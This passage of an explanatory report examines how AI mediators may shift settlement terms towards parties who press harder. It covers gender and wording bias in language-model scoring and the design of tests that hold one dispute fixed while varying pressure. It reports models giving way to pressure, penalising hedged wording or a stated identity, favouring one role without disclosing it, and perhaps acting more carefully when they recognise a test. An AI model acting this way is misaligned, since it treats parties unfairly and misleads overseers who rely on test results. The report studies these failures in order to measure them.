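| "Lee should have cleaned the flat." | The mediator's view of the facts, which may soon affect the terms |

Besides the amount, the terms include payment dates, apologies, admissions of fault and which options are still under discussion. A mediator could hold to £500 after Rowan's outburst but drop one of Lee's suggestions without saying so.

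Reviewers often struggle to judge tone and terms together, because a kind message makes its proposal look fairer. One reviewer can read the messages with the figures and conditions removed, while another reads only a list of the terms.

Neither of them will notice criticism that the mediator never sent. To look for it, a tester can use Li and colleagues' comparison, giving the model Rowan's account as something a third person wrote, asking how strong the claim is, and comparing the answer with what the mediator told Rowan. The model's reasoning is also worth checking if the operator can read it. Tang and colleagues analysed turns where a model had given in, and found that its reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of them. If a mediator's reasoning supports £500 but its message proposes £575, that needs investigating.

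Software can search a long log for outbursts, but reviewers should not rely on it alone. Rakshit and colleagues warn that automatic methods might label some groups as angry and lead to unfair treatment. The ratings in Hale and Gratch's experiment also matched human judgements far better for anger (a correlation of 0.58) than for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). A reviewer who relies on such ratings will probably find Rowan's anger and miss Lee's distress, so someone should read Lee's messages in full.

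## Working out who loses when assertiveness is rewarded

When a mediator rewards pressure, the party who presses less loses money. If some groups press less than others on average, or get less for pressing equally hard, the mediator will produce unequal results for them, even if nobody has told it to treat them differently.

### How a neutral-looking rule produces a gap

Suppose an operator instructs a mediator to respond to what each party presses for, and in practice the mediator moves £50 towards a party each time that party makes a demand. People in group A make three demands per case on average and people in group B make two, but their claims are equally strong. When an A and a B dispute a £1,000 deposit, the mediator moves an average of £150 towards A and £100 towards B. A ends up with £550 and B with £450, which is £50 less than B would get from the even split their equal claims justify.

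The loss grows if B's demands also count for less. If each of A's demands is worth £50 and each of B's only £30, A ends up with £590 and B loses £90. In general, if *n* is the average number of demands and *p* is what the mediator pays for each,

B's loss = *p*(A) × (*n*(A) − *n*(B)) + *n*(B) × (*p*(A) − *p*(B)).

In this example, £50 of the gap comes from pressing less, and £40 comes from getting less for the same amount of pressing. An operator who equalised that return would remove only the £40.

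This loss arises only when someone from group A faces someone from group B. If the two groups are equally common and meet at random, half of group B's cases are against another member of B, and the average loss in those cases is zero. A reviewer who averaged over all of group B's cases would therefore see half the gap.

Assertiveness also varies within each group. If the number of demands has a standard deviation of two in each group, the B makes more demands than the A in about 36% of mixed cases. The rule penalises quiet people in both groups, so adding £50 for every B would overpay some Bs and not compensate quiet As.

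Assertiveness does not always help. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), language models with assigned personalities negotiated a sale, and competitive sellers won 65% of their games while altruistic sellers won 15%. But in the job offer negotiations simulated in *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), highly agreeable candidates closed more deals and scored more points. The difference may depend partly on how much a party loses if the negotiation fails. A mediator under pressure to settle makes failure less likely for the assertive party, because it tries to keep the talks going.

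### Do women press less, or get less for pressing?

Research on women in negotiation has looked at both parts of the loss, and some of it supports the first. *Women are more reluctant than men to initiate negotiations*, a page from the Dutch group Athena's Angels, summarises a 2007 study by Small and colleagues. Women were less likely than men to start a negotiation when the researchers described the situation as an opportunity to negotiate, but the gap shrank when they called it an opportunity to ask. Lee might therefore say less to a mediator that invites Lee to "make a counter-offer" than to one that asks what else Lee would like.

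Women may also have good reason to hold back. In *Social incentives for gender differences in the propensity to initiate negotiations*, Bowles, Babcock and Lai (2007) had people judge job candidates who either accepted an offer or tried to negotiate for more. When participants in a further experiment imagined being the candidate, women were less inclined than men to negotiate with a male evaluator, and nervousness explained the difference. An earlier version of the paper, *It Depends Who Is Asking and Who You Ask*, reports that male evaluators penalised only women for trying to negotiate, while female evaluators penalised both sexes. This penalty for assertiveness is known as backlash.

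Amanatullah and Morris (2010), cited in *ACE* (2024), which describes a negotiation-coaching system, attribute the gender difference in assertiveness to women's fear of backlash. The difference shrank when women negotiated on behalf of others, which a fixed lack of assertiveness would not explain.

Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2018) found in *Do women ask?* that women asked for pay rises as often as men but received them less often. If this is typical, coaching women to ask more would not close that gap. A 2015 meta-analysis of negotiation studies by Mazei and colleagues found that men got better economic results on average, but the gap depended heavily on the circumstances and was smaller when negotiators had experience or knew the range of possible deals.

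Most of this research is about pay requests, where the person who hears the request also decides on it and may have to work with the candidate afterwards. A mediator doesn't decide on the request or work with the person who made it. Rowan's position is closer to that of the evaluators in these studies, because he can refuse Lee's request and may resent it.

### Women's results in mediation and in court

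Legal scholars worried that mediation would make these differences worse, because a mediator has fewer rules to follow than a judge, who works in public. LaFree and Rack, in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, cite Trina Grillo's 1991 article on the dangers of mediation for women as one of several works that raise this concern. One suggestion in this literature is that women may settle for less because they value relationships above money.

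LaFree and Rack tested the idea on small claims of up to $5,000 in Albuquerque, New Mexico, from 1990 and 1991, comparing 312 cases that a judge decided with 154 that volunteers mediated. Court awards averaged 65% of the amount claimed, and mediated agreements averaged 61%. After they allowed for the type of case, the gender and ethnic differences in court disappeared. In mediation some ethnic differences remained, and women from ethnic minorities who brought claims received less when both mediators were women.

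Hermann, LaFree and colleagues (1993) had already reported on the same project in *MetroCourt Project Final Report*. They found no effect of gender on monetary outcomes, except that women defending a claim paid less in mediation than in court, contrary to the worry.

These results rule out a very large loss for women in that programme, but not a loss of the size in the example. The mediated cases included 72 women and 81 men as claimants, and the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.38, so a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 or more, which is £170 on a £1,000 claim. Reliably detecting a £50 loss on the same claim would take about 900 claimants of each sex. The finding about minority women rests on at most 21 claimants, so it could easily be due to chance.

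LaFree and Rack also had to leave out mediations that ended without agreement or with something other than money, such as a repair or the return of belongings. If women more often walked away from poor offers, or traded cash for something they valued more, the ratio would not reflect it. The ratio also did not measure how hard anyone had pressed, so even a clear gap would not have shown that pressing caused it.

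*Minorities, Mediation and Method* (Bernard, 2008), a study of 125 small-claims mediations involving minorities in Oklahoma City, suggests instead that gender may matter more than ethnicity, and social class more than either. Because the study is qualitative and first-person, it can help identify what to look for but can't measure the size of a gap. The comparisons with court have a different weakness, because people who choose mediation may have different disputes. *The Effectiveness of Court Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* reviewed seven small-claims studies that included tried cases and found that only one had assigned cases more or less at random.

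Hermann and colleagues report that minority women were the most satisfied with mediation, although they were more likely to receive less as claimants and to pay more as defendants. White women paid less in mediation but were the least satisfied. An operator who checks only user satisfaction could therefore miss a group that was losing money.

### How directly people press

People also learn different conventions about how openly to press a claim. Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001) compared American and Japanese managers in simulated negotiations. The Americans told each other their priorities directly. The Japanese managers revealed theirs indirectly but were not passive, since they used more persuasion with each other. But they changed their behaviour when they negotiated with Americans.

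A mediator that counts explicit demands could underestimate how much an issue matters to someone who signals a priority by repeating an offer or avoiding a subject. It should ask both parties what matters most to them.

A mediator should not infer a person's style from their nationality, because a cultural average describes many people at once, and the same person may be blunt with a brother and deferential with a landlord. In the experiments that ScienceBlog described, Asian and Asian American participants responded differently to anger once the researchers told them it was acceptable. If the mediator labels Lee as coming from a "low-assertion culture" and assumes that Lee secretly wants more, it is guessing instead of relying on Lee's own account.

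### Penalties for soft wording and penalties for identity

A language model could disadvantage women in at least two ways. It might give less to anyone who writes softly, which would affect women only to the extent that they write more softly than men. Or it might give less to anyone it identifies as a woman, whatever she writes. These invented settlement figures illustrate both effects, along with a form of backlash.

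| Name on the message | Tentative request | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | £460 | £500 |
| Emily | £440 | £450 |

Daniel gets £40 less when he writes tentatively than when he writes plainly, a penalty for soft wording. Emily gets £20 less than Daniel for the same tentative message, a penalty for identity. Writing plainly gains her only £10, so advising both to "be more direct" would widen the gap between them.

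### What models do with hedged wording

Hedging means softening a statement with words such as "I think", "perhaps" or "might". Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven fairly small models score job-interview answers on a five-point scale. Each answer had a hedged and a confident version with the same content. The hedged versions averaged 2.61, about 20% lower than the confident versions' average of 3.28.

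Newer models show the same tendency, though usually less strongly. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, rewrote 504 research papers in several styles and had six models review each version. One pair of rewrites differed in confidence, with "poses a clear methodological challenge" in one version and "appears challenging" in the other. In a second pair, one version used vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native academic English and the other used those typical of non-native academic English. Both were grammatically correct.

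| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Native style scored higher | Non-native style scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

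The remaining papers in each comparison were ties. All six models favoured the confident versions, but none showed a reliable preference for native style. The differences could also affect decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues then varied hedges and emphatic words separately with three of the models. Adding hedges to a confident paper lowered its score with all three, while removing emphasis made a reliable difference with only one. This fits the conformity experiments, where "absolutely certain" persuaded models less than a plain statement did. Lee may therefore lose by writing "perhaps", even if Rowan gains little by insisting he is certain.

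Some hedges are informative, so a mediator should not ignore them all. If Lee writes "I think the stain was there when we moved in", Lee may be unsure, and an unsure witness deserves less weight. Part of the penalty in the paper reviews may have been reasonable for the same reason, since an automatic check of factual consistency rated the hedged versions as the least faithful to the originals.

But people also hedge out of politeness. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that they do so more with someone of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. A tenant writing to a landlord may hedge even when sure of a fact. The mediator can find out by asking Lee how sure Lee is and why. There is no reason to discount "I was sort of hoping for £550", since it makes no uncertain claim about the facts.

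Hedging penalties probably explain little of the average difference between men and women. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men 20.3. In the paper reviews, about 13 extra hedges per thousand words went with a drop of 0.4 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten-point scale. If the effect were proportional, the women's 1.8 extra hedges would lower their average score by about 0.06 points. Interview speech and paper writing are not really comparable, but this shows how a penalty can lower heavy hedgers' scores a good deal while barely separating the averages for men and women.

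### Learners' errors and other languages

The paper reviews may understate the effect on people who write with difficulty, because the non-native versions were polished. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared real emails by learners of Japanese with native speakers' rewritings. Six models rated the learners' emails lower for competence and warmth, without being told who wrote which. The gap was largest for fluency, where a low rating may be accurate, but lower ratings for competence and warmth are more worrying in a mediator that has to decide whose account to believe.

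AI evaluators can also favour less common languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), they scored identical content in 23 languages and gave higher scores in those with less text to train on. If Rowan writes in English and Lee in one of those languages, an operator can't predict from the other experiments which of them the model will favour.

### Complaints about money

The test closest to a dispute gave more reassuring results. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles that varied with the supposed writer's age, education, social status and type of area. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

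Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better. On the 1,000 complaints Priest set aside for the final test, no gap in the rate of money awards exceeded half a percentage point. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to the style of the supposed writer. The gaps are larger in relative terms because only about one complaint in ten received money. Across all 3,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini awarded money about 8% less often to the low-status style than to the high-status one.

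Individual complainants faced a bigger risk than the group averages suggest. The same complaint written in two styles led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, depending on the system. Most of these differences had no consistent direction, so they cancelled out across groups, but an individual could still end up with nothing. Some rewrites accidentally changed a fact, but the inconsistency remained when Priest excluded those that two checking models flagged.

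Priest did not vary gender or confidence, and the systems chose among three remedies with no opponent present. A mediator can move a proposal by £20, so a slight preference that would rarely change a choice among three remedies could shift every settlement a little.

### What models do with a name or a stated gender

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tests the effect of identity alone by asking models for advice on negotiating a job offer while keeping the candidate's qualifications and circumstances the same. In 6,000 open-ended requests, candidates who said they were men got salary targets $2,408 higher on average than those who said they were women. In another 80,000 requests, where only the first name and pronouns showed the candidate's gender, all four models still suggested higher targets for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594,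 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915.

These candidates had not hedged or asked for less, so soft wording cannot explain the difference. The models also ranked 25 possible terms of employment, putting remote work and parental leave higher for women and company shares and relocation costs higher for men. The prompts contained nothing about children or preferences. Born and colleagues acknowledge that women may on average value flexibility more, but point out that applying an average to someone who has stated no preference is still discrimination.

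The effect of identity can also go against men. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,298 stories in which a user admits to bad behaviour, such as secretly spending shared money. Each story began with either "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Ten models were harsher on the men. They placed full blame on male users 23 percentage points more often in conflicts between partners and 6 points more often in public conflicts. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten, scored all the replies, including its own. The stories about couples also switched the partner's gender, so part of the larger gap may reflect how models respond to men's behaviour towards women. Even so, a mediator might suggest less money for a woman and assign more blame to a man in the same case.

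### From scores and advice to settlements

No experiment has shown that an AI mediator gives women, non-native speakers or any other group less money for equal claims. Studies of people show that how people press their claims and how others respond can differ between groups, and studies of AI models show that wording and identity can change the scores and advice the models give. These effects could lead a mediator to produce worse settlements for some groups in several ways, but this is an inference.

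One risk is that the mediator guesses people's priorities. In NYU's example of a divorce, Carol had shown by her points that she cared most about custody. A model that assumed this from her name might offer her custody and less money before she had stated any preference, and the result would look like a sensible trade. To guard against this, the mediator can use only priorities that a party has stated, and ask both parties about every issue.

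A party's preparation could have a similar effect. If Lee asks a chatbot what to request and it suggests £500 instead of £550, a mediator that splits the difference between the opening positions will give Lee £25 less. The mediator would have treated both parties the same way, and the source of the loss would not appear in its log.

Dyspute.ai instructs Adri to ignore demographic and socioeconomic information, but this does not address wording, because the hedges and grammar remain in the messages. The instruction may not fully remove the effect of identity either. In the multi-user tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still partly followed job titles after being told to disregard them.

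Adri's summaries might help by putting both accounts in a similar style. When Priest had a model rewrite complaints into one plain style, GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and status almost disappeared. But the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another system, so an operator would have to test the summaries with the model that reads them.

Hale and Gratch's data could provide a first check for a gap between men and women. Of the people they recruited, 55% were men and 43% were women, and the sellers all faced an AI buyer with the same priorities. Comparing the sellers' points by gender, with and without the AI mediator, would reveal a large gap but miss a small one, because the 164 sellers were spread over three conditions.

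## Testing a mediator with the same dispute and different pressure

To test whether a mediator gives way to pressure, a tester can give it the same dispute several times, change only how hard each side presses, and compare the terms it proposes. Settled cases can't show this, because the people who press harder may also have better claims. The experiment tests the "once and calmly" standard directly. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) uses the same principle for a single user, comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the question comes with a false claim that sounds authoritative.

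### Choosing the disputes

The disputes should resemble the ones the service will handle. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI mediators on simulated disputes in eight fields. On average, the mediators closed 41% of the remaining disagreement in transactional disputes but only 17% in disputes inside organisations. A mediator that does well on disputes over deposits may therefore do badly on workplace disputes.

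Each dispute also needs a range of terms that both parties would accept. Only one split can settle the original deposit case, so a mediator aiming only for a settlement would propose that split regardless of pressure. For testing, suppose instead that Rowan drops his refusal and that each party would accept as little as £350. Any share for Rowan between £350 and £650 could then settle the case.

The test should include both disputes where the evidence clearly favours one side and disputes where it doesn't. Models in the puzzle experiments mostly yielded on questions they couldn't solve, so a mediator may resist pressure in the clear disputes and yield to it in the others.

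### Writing the versions

The tester starts with a calm version, in which each party politely states their demand, reasons and evidence once. Rowan asks for £800 and attaches his cleaning invoice. Lee asks for £550.

The tester then writes two versions in which one party applies pressure. In the first, Rowan makes the same points in six angry messages while Lee's messages stay as they were. In the second, Lee sends six angry messages and Rowan stays calm. The angry messages should be about equally long and equally angry in both versions, and the demands must not change, because a higher opening demand could by itself affect the mediator's response.

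It also helps to write a version in which one party sends extra messages that apply no pressure, such as "Thanks, I'll check back later". In Hu and Qu's conformity experiments, even neutral reminders made models give up some right answers, so the extra text might cause part of any shift in the mediator's response.

At least two readers should then independently compare each pressed version with the calm one and list any fact, reason, need or priority that appears in only one. If Rowan's angry version includes "I've lost two days' work over this", that is a new fact, and the tester has to delete it or add it to the calm version. Readers should look for differences instead of counting the points on each side, since the two people who counted arguments for Suttle and Lillis hardly ever agreed.

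The readers should also say which side presses harder. If they can't tell, the pressure is too weak for a result of zero to mean much. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) includes a check of this kind. It rewrote arguments to change their emotional intensity while keeping their meaning, and found that people's judgements of how convincing the arguments were stayed the same in over half of cases.

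### Running the versions

A test should deliver messages to the mediator as the real service would, one at a time and with the mediator's earlier proposals left in the conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models endorse an argument more often when a user sends it as a reply to the model's own answer than when both positions appear side by side. A tester who pastes the whole exchange into one prompt may therefore see the mediator yield less than it would with real parties.

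The tester runs each version many times, starting fresh each time. Rowan should write first in half the runs and Lee in the other half, and the names should also swap places, so that the effects of order and identity don't get mixed up with the effect of pressure.

### Measuring the shift

Suppose the mediator's proposals have these averages (the figures are invented).

| Version | Rowan gets | Lee gets |
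|---|---|---|
| Both calm | £510 | £490 |
| Rowan presses | £570 | £430 |
| Lee presses | £480 | £520 |

Pressing gains Rowan £60 and Lee £30. The measure is the average shift in terms towards the pressing party. If *c* is Rowan's average share when both are calm, *r* his share when he presses and *l* his share when Lee presses, then

shift = ½ × [(*r* − *c*) + (*c* − *l*)] = (*r* − *l*) / 2.

Here the result is (570 − 480) / 2 = £45, or 4.5% of the deposit. A negative result would mean that the mediator penalises people for pressing their case.

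The calm version cancels out of the formula, but the tester still needs it to see that Rowan gained twice as much as Lee by pressing, and that the mediator favoured Rowan by £10 even when neither pressed.

Scoring the outcome of a dispute about more than money requires a common scale. Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies, then scored a deal by adding up the points for whatever the seller obtained, with a partial refund counting half. A tester can set such points for both parties in advance. The two parties' scores should stay separate, because a proposal that gives Rowan 10 more points may lower Lee's score by 10 or leave it unchanged.

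### How many runs are enough

The simplest analysis is to pair each run in which Rowan presses with one in which Lee presses, and count how often Rowan's share is higher in the run where he presses. The tester leaves out ties. If pressure doesn't affect the mediator, Rowan's share would be higher when he presses in about 50% of the remaining pairs.

Suppose the true win rate is 55%. The usual test allows a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and testers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That requires

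*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780 independent trials.

A win rate of 60% needs only about 190 trials, while 52% needs about 4,900.

A win rate of 55% may reflect only a small difference in money. If individual proposals vary with a standard deviation of £60, the average shift is only about £5. Comparing the amounts instead of counting wins would then reduce the number of pairs needed from 780 to about 500. About ten pairs would be enough to detect a £45 shift.

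Independence matters more than the exact number of pairs. Runs of the same dispute tend to come out alike, so 39 disputes run 20 times each provide less information than 780 independent pairs. If the correlation between runs of the same dispute is 0.1, the tester needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many pairs, which is about 2,260 pairs from 113 disputes. Adding disputes usually helps more than adding runs.

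### The mirror test

A mediator that ignored both parties would have a shift of zero, so the tester also needs a version in which one party supplies new information that should change the proposal. Suppose Rowan produces a bank statement showing that he paid £600 of the deposit and Lee paid £400. The evidence supports £600 for Rowan, so the proposal should rise by about £100.

Combining the two tests gives four versions, again with invented figures.

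| Rowan's average share | No new evidence | With the bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan is calm | £510 | £590 |
| Rowan presses | £570 | £640 |

The calm mediator moves £80 in response to the statement when it should move £100, so it is fairly receptive. It also moves £50 to £60 in response to pressure, when it should not move at all. An instruction to "stand firm" might reduce its response to the statement as well as its response to pressure, and this would be visible in the table.

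Lee should also supply evidence. If the mediator moves £80 for Rowan's statement but £30 for an equally good one from Lee, it is failing the quieter party even if neither raises their voice.

Pulipaka and colleagues use a similar pair of rules to score conversations with one user. In their example, a team lead wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A model should not change its view when the user replies "I need you to take my side", but should when the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits doing so. They criticise an earlier benchmark, SycEval, for counting any change of answer as sycophancy.

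### The closest experiment

Suttle and Lillis's legal study comes closest to this design, because two sides argue before one model and the researchers change who argues but not the case. They chose 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and treated the disagreement as a sign that competent lawyers could reasonably decide either way.

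GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. The judges were 20 configurations of large and small models, many of them the same model at two levels of reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and picked a winner. The experiment had 24,000 trials.

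Chance decided which advocate argued which side, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from this as

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins in *n* trials against each other. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

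Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% of trials before the least persuadable judge and in over 90% before the most persuadable.

Chance inflates these scores slightly, because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead and so a random lead in either direction raises the score. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times per judge in each of the two set-ups. With that many meetings, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average. All the judges scored significantly above chance, but the lowest score, 0.08, is only about twice that. A test of pressure avoids this problem because it specifies in advance which party is pressing and so records the direction of the lead.

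The experiment also gives little evidence about how the judges would treat other cases, since all the trials used the same 15. And it varied the advocates' skill rather than how much pressure they applied. A judge may properly prefer a better argument, but Rowan's sixth angry message gives the mediator no reason to favor Rowan's side.

### Firm judges and confused judges

A low persuadability score can mean that a judge is sticking to its own view. It can also mean that the judge can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, so both advocates win about equally often. Suttle and Lillis ran further tests to distinguish these cases and found that five judges with nearly the same score were very different.

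| Judge | Persuadability | Decision changed when the order of the sides was reversed | Decision changed after hearing only the other side | Cases with a consistent preference for one party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 80% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 53% |

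(The first three and Magistral are the versions with more reasoning, and GPT-5-nano the one with the least. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the two middle tests.)

The three large models mostly kept the same view of the case. GPT-5-nano changed its decision more than half the time when the sides swapped places, and almost any unanswered argument swayed it. It would be a poor choice of judge, despite having one of the lowest persuadability scores of all 20 judges.

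A mediator can also get a low shift because its proposals are inconsistent. If they jump between £400 and £600 from run to run, that variation may hide the effect of Rowan's pressure. The tester should therefore report how much the proposals vary when the input stays the same, and check that the mediator responds in the mirror test.

### Legal content and rhetorical form

Suttle and Lillis also tested whether the judges were responding to what the advocates argued or to how they argued it. In one set-up the advocates saw only the facts, and in another they also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If the judges were responding to content, the summary should have helped weaker advocates catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges when the advocates had the summary, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

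When two copies of the same model argued against each other and only one had the summary, the summary helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1. The GPT-4o copy with the summary won 56% to 68% of the time, and the GPT-5.1 copy with it won 51% to 59%. This suggests that the summary supplied points GPT-4o would otherwise have missed.

A third test compared countries. Models have probably read much more American law than Irish law, so judges that respond to legal substance should be better at telling good American arguments from bad ones. Persuadability was higher for the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the differences between countries were statistically significant in only 13. Persuadability could also have been higher because the advocates' arguments differed more in quality on American law.

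These tests don't show how much content matters, and the two law graduates only partly agreed with the judge models. Both graduates and the judge models rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate, but the models consistently rated GPT-4o the weakest and neither graduate did. The models were evidently responding to something that the graduates did not consider important. Even when readers confirm that an angry message adds no new information, some other feature of its wording may influence a mediator.

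### What evaluations of AI mediators have measured

Evaluations of AI mediators have mostly measured how well they mediate, not which party they favour. In an early evaluation, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a set of written disputes. According to Hale and Gratch, the models were better at choosing suitable ways to intervene and at writing compelling messages.

*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) examined online arguments between users. Three large models proposed principles for each conversation, another merged them into a checklist, and an AI judge used the checklist to give each mediation a score out of 10. One score for a whole conversation can't show whether the mediator moved towards either person.

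*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* comes closer to this test because it gave some simulated parties a "competing" style, which puts self-interest first and often tries to dominate. One competing party cut the share of successful mediations from 82% to 29%, and the share fell to 11% when every party competed. Competing didn't seem to help, in the sense that most such talks failed. The researchers also measured satisfaction, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit, but not which party the proposals favoured, so what a competing party got when talks succeeded is unknown.

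The mediators in that study had to write a final solution whether or not the parties agreed. A researcher could therefore compare the solutions to the same dispute with and without a competing party, and count how often that party did better when it competed. The result would need careful interpretation, since a competing party may make new demands as well as press harder for its old ones.

Yun and colleagues varied the parties' styles as well, and also paired calm parties with emotionally reactive ones. Their main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes:

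consensus gain = (agreement with the mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without).

If agreement would have reached 0.4 without a mediator and reaches 0.6 with one, the gain is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33%. The best mediator averaged 34%, and every mediator did worse when both parties were reactive. The formula gives the same score whether Lee accepts Rowan's terms or Rowan accepts Lee's. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure fairness, but their scoring software records each party's position during the talks, so the records may already show whose position changed.

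Hale and Gratch scored each side separately but did not vary how hard either party pressed. The more the parties' priorities differed, the more points sellers gained from having an AI mediator instead of a human one. The same effect for buyers was too weak to distinguish from chance.

### Two users, one of whom presses harder

No published experiment appears to have given one mediator two users of equal standing and made only one of them press harder. Among the closest experiments, Suttle and Lillis had two equal sides but varied skill, Shu Yang and colleagues had several users but gave them different ranks, and Ben Natan and Tsur had a real conflict of interest but only one of the two people present.

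*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when two characters have equal standing and neither applies pressure. Five small and medium-sized models were told to act as two opposed characters at once, such as a buyer and a seller, with neither given priority. For each of eight such pairs, the models answered 20 questions, ten designed to favour each character. Another model labelled each answer and placed it on a scale from one character's position to the other's.

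In 45% of cases, the answer followed one character and ignored the other. Only 30% of answers were compromises, and 35% of those still leaned to one side. In the buyer and seller pair, which is the most like a dispute over money, 48% of answers took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's, and most of the apparent compromises also favoured the buyer.

A mediator may therefore favour one role, such as the landlord over the tenant, before anybody has pressed, so the test compares each pressed version with a calm one instead of with an even split. The models also often failed to disclose the conflict between the two roles. They called the roles incompatible in 72% of replies when asked directly, but in only 22% of their ordinary answers. A mediator that favours one party may likewise not disclose it.

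### Simulated disputants

Language models can cheaply replace people in long tests, where the parties have to respond to the mediator, but they can make a mediator look safer or more dangerous than it is. *CC-Mediation* (2026) instructs its simulated disputants not to write "You've convinced me" or "I see your point now", and to change the subject under pressure without changing their position. Those instructions may suit a study of clashing values, but a simulated Lee who followed them would never accept £350, so the mediator would seem harmless in a test that looked only at final settlements. A simulated Lee who gave in too easily would make the same mediator look dangerous.

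Simulated people may also be too articulate. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation*, legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with versions that other experts had reconstructed from the same cases. They thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively in half of the cases, and the reconstructed parties did in only one case.

Simulated disputants can also show the wrong amount of emotion. Yun and colleagues asked people which of two simulated disputants was more reactive, and the answers matched the intended settings 87% of the time for the best simulator and 70% for the worst. In *ProMediate* (2025), three people rated 200 simulated conversations for how natural they sounded and how well they reflected the intended conflict styles. These checks are worth doing, but a natural-sounding conversation doesn't prove that real people would concede the same amount.

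The basic test avoids most of this because the parties' messages are written in advance and the tester measures only the mediator's proposals. To measure drift over 15 rounds, the tester needs simulated parties. It then helps to run each dispute without a mediator too, as Yun and colleagues did. If Rowan would have talked Lee into £650 without a mediator, a mediator that lets him have £545 is protecting Lee, even though it concedes something to Rowan.

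### Mediators that recognise a test

A model may behave more carefully when its messages look like a test. A deposit dispute repeated 780 times with round numbers and no typing errors is fairly easy to recognise as one, and a mediator that holds to £500 in the test may not do so with customers. The tester can instead use real cases with the parties' consent, changing the identifying details but keeping the spelling mistakes and irrelevant remarks.

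The operator can also compare test results with the service's own logs. If the shift is £5 in tests but proposals in real cases move £40 further after angry messages than after calm ones, the model may be recognising the test, or real angry messages may contain more new information than the test's do. If the operator can read the model's reasoning, remarks that the dispute looks artificial are worth counting, though a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

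### Scoring empathy as concession

A scorer who reads whole transcripts may count "I can see why the cleaning upset you" as giving way. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise ELEPHANT, the benchmark that gave models both sides of the same conflict, because its scoring can treat warranted warmth as a failure. An operator who tuned a mediator on such scores would make it colder, and it might still propose £570.

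A scorer can just as easily make the reverse mistake, passing a proposal that has moved £60 towards Rowan after seeing a balanced summary, an apology to both sides and the word "compromise". In *Silent Arbitration*, a third of the compromises favoured one side. The main score should therefore come from the proposed terms alone. Software can read the amounts, and people who haven't seen the messages can judge the rest, such as who has to apologise and when each party's payment is due.

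## Choosing rules that make pushing pay less

If a test shows that Rowan gains £45 by pressing, the operator can look for a firmer model or change the procedure. Some procedures keep pressure from reaching the model that drafts the terms, while others restrict when the model may revise a draft or set the terms by a method that anger can't influence. Most of these procedures come from human mediation and arbitration, and nobody appears to have tried them on an AI mediator when one party presses harder, so an operator should run the same-dispute test with and without each rule.

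### Separate statements of equal length

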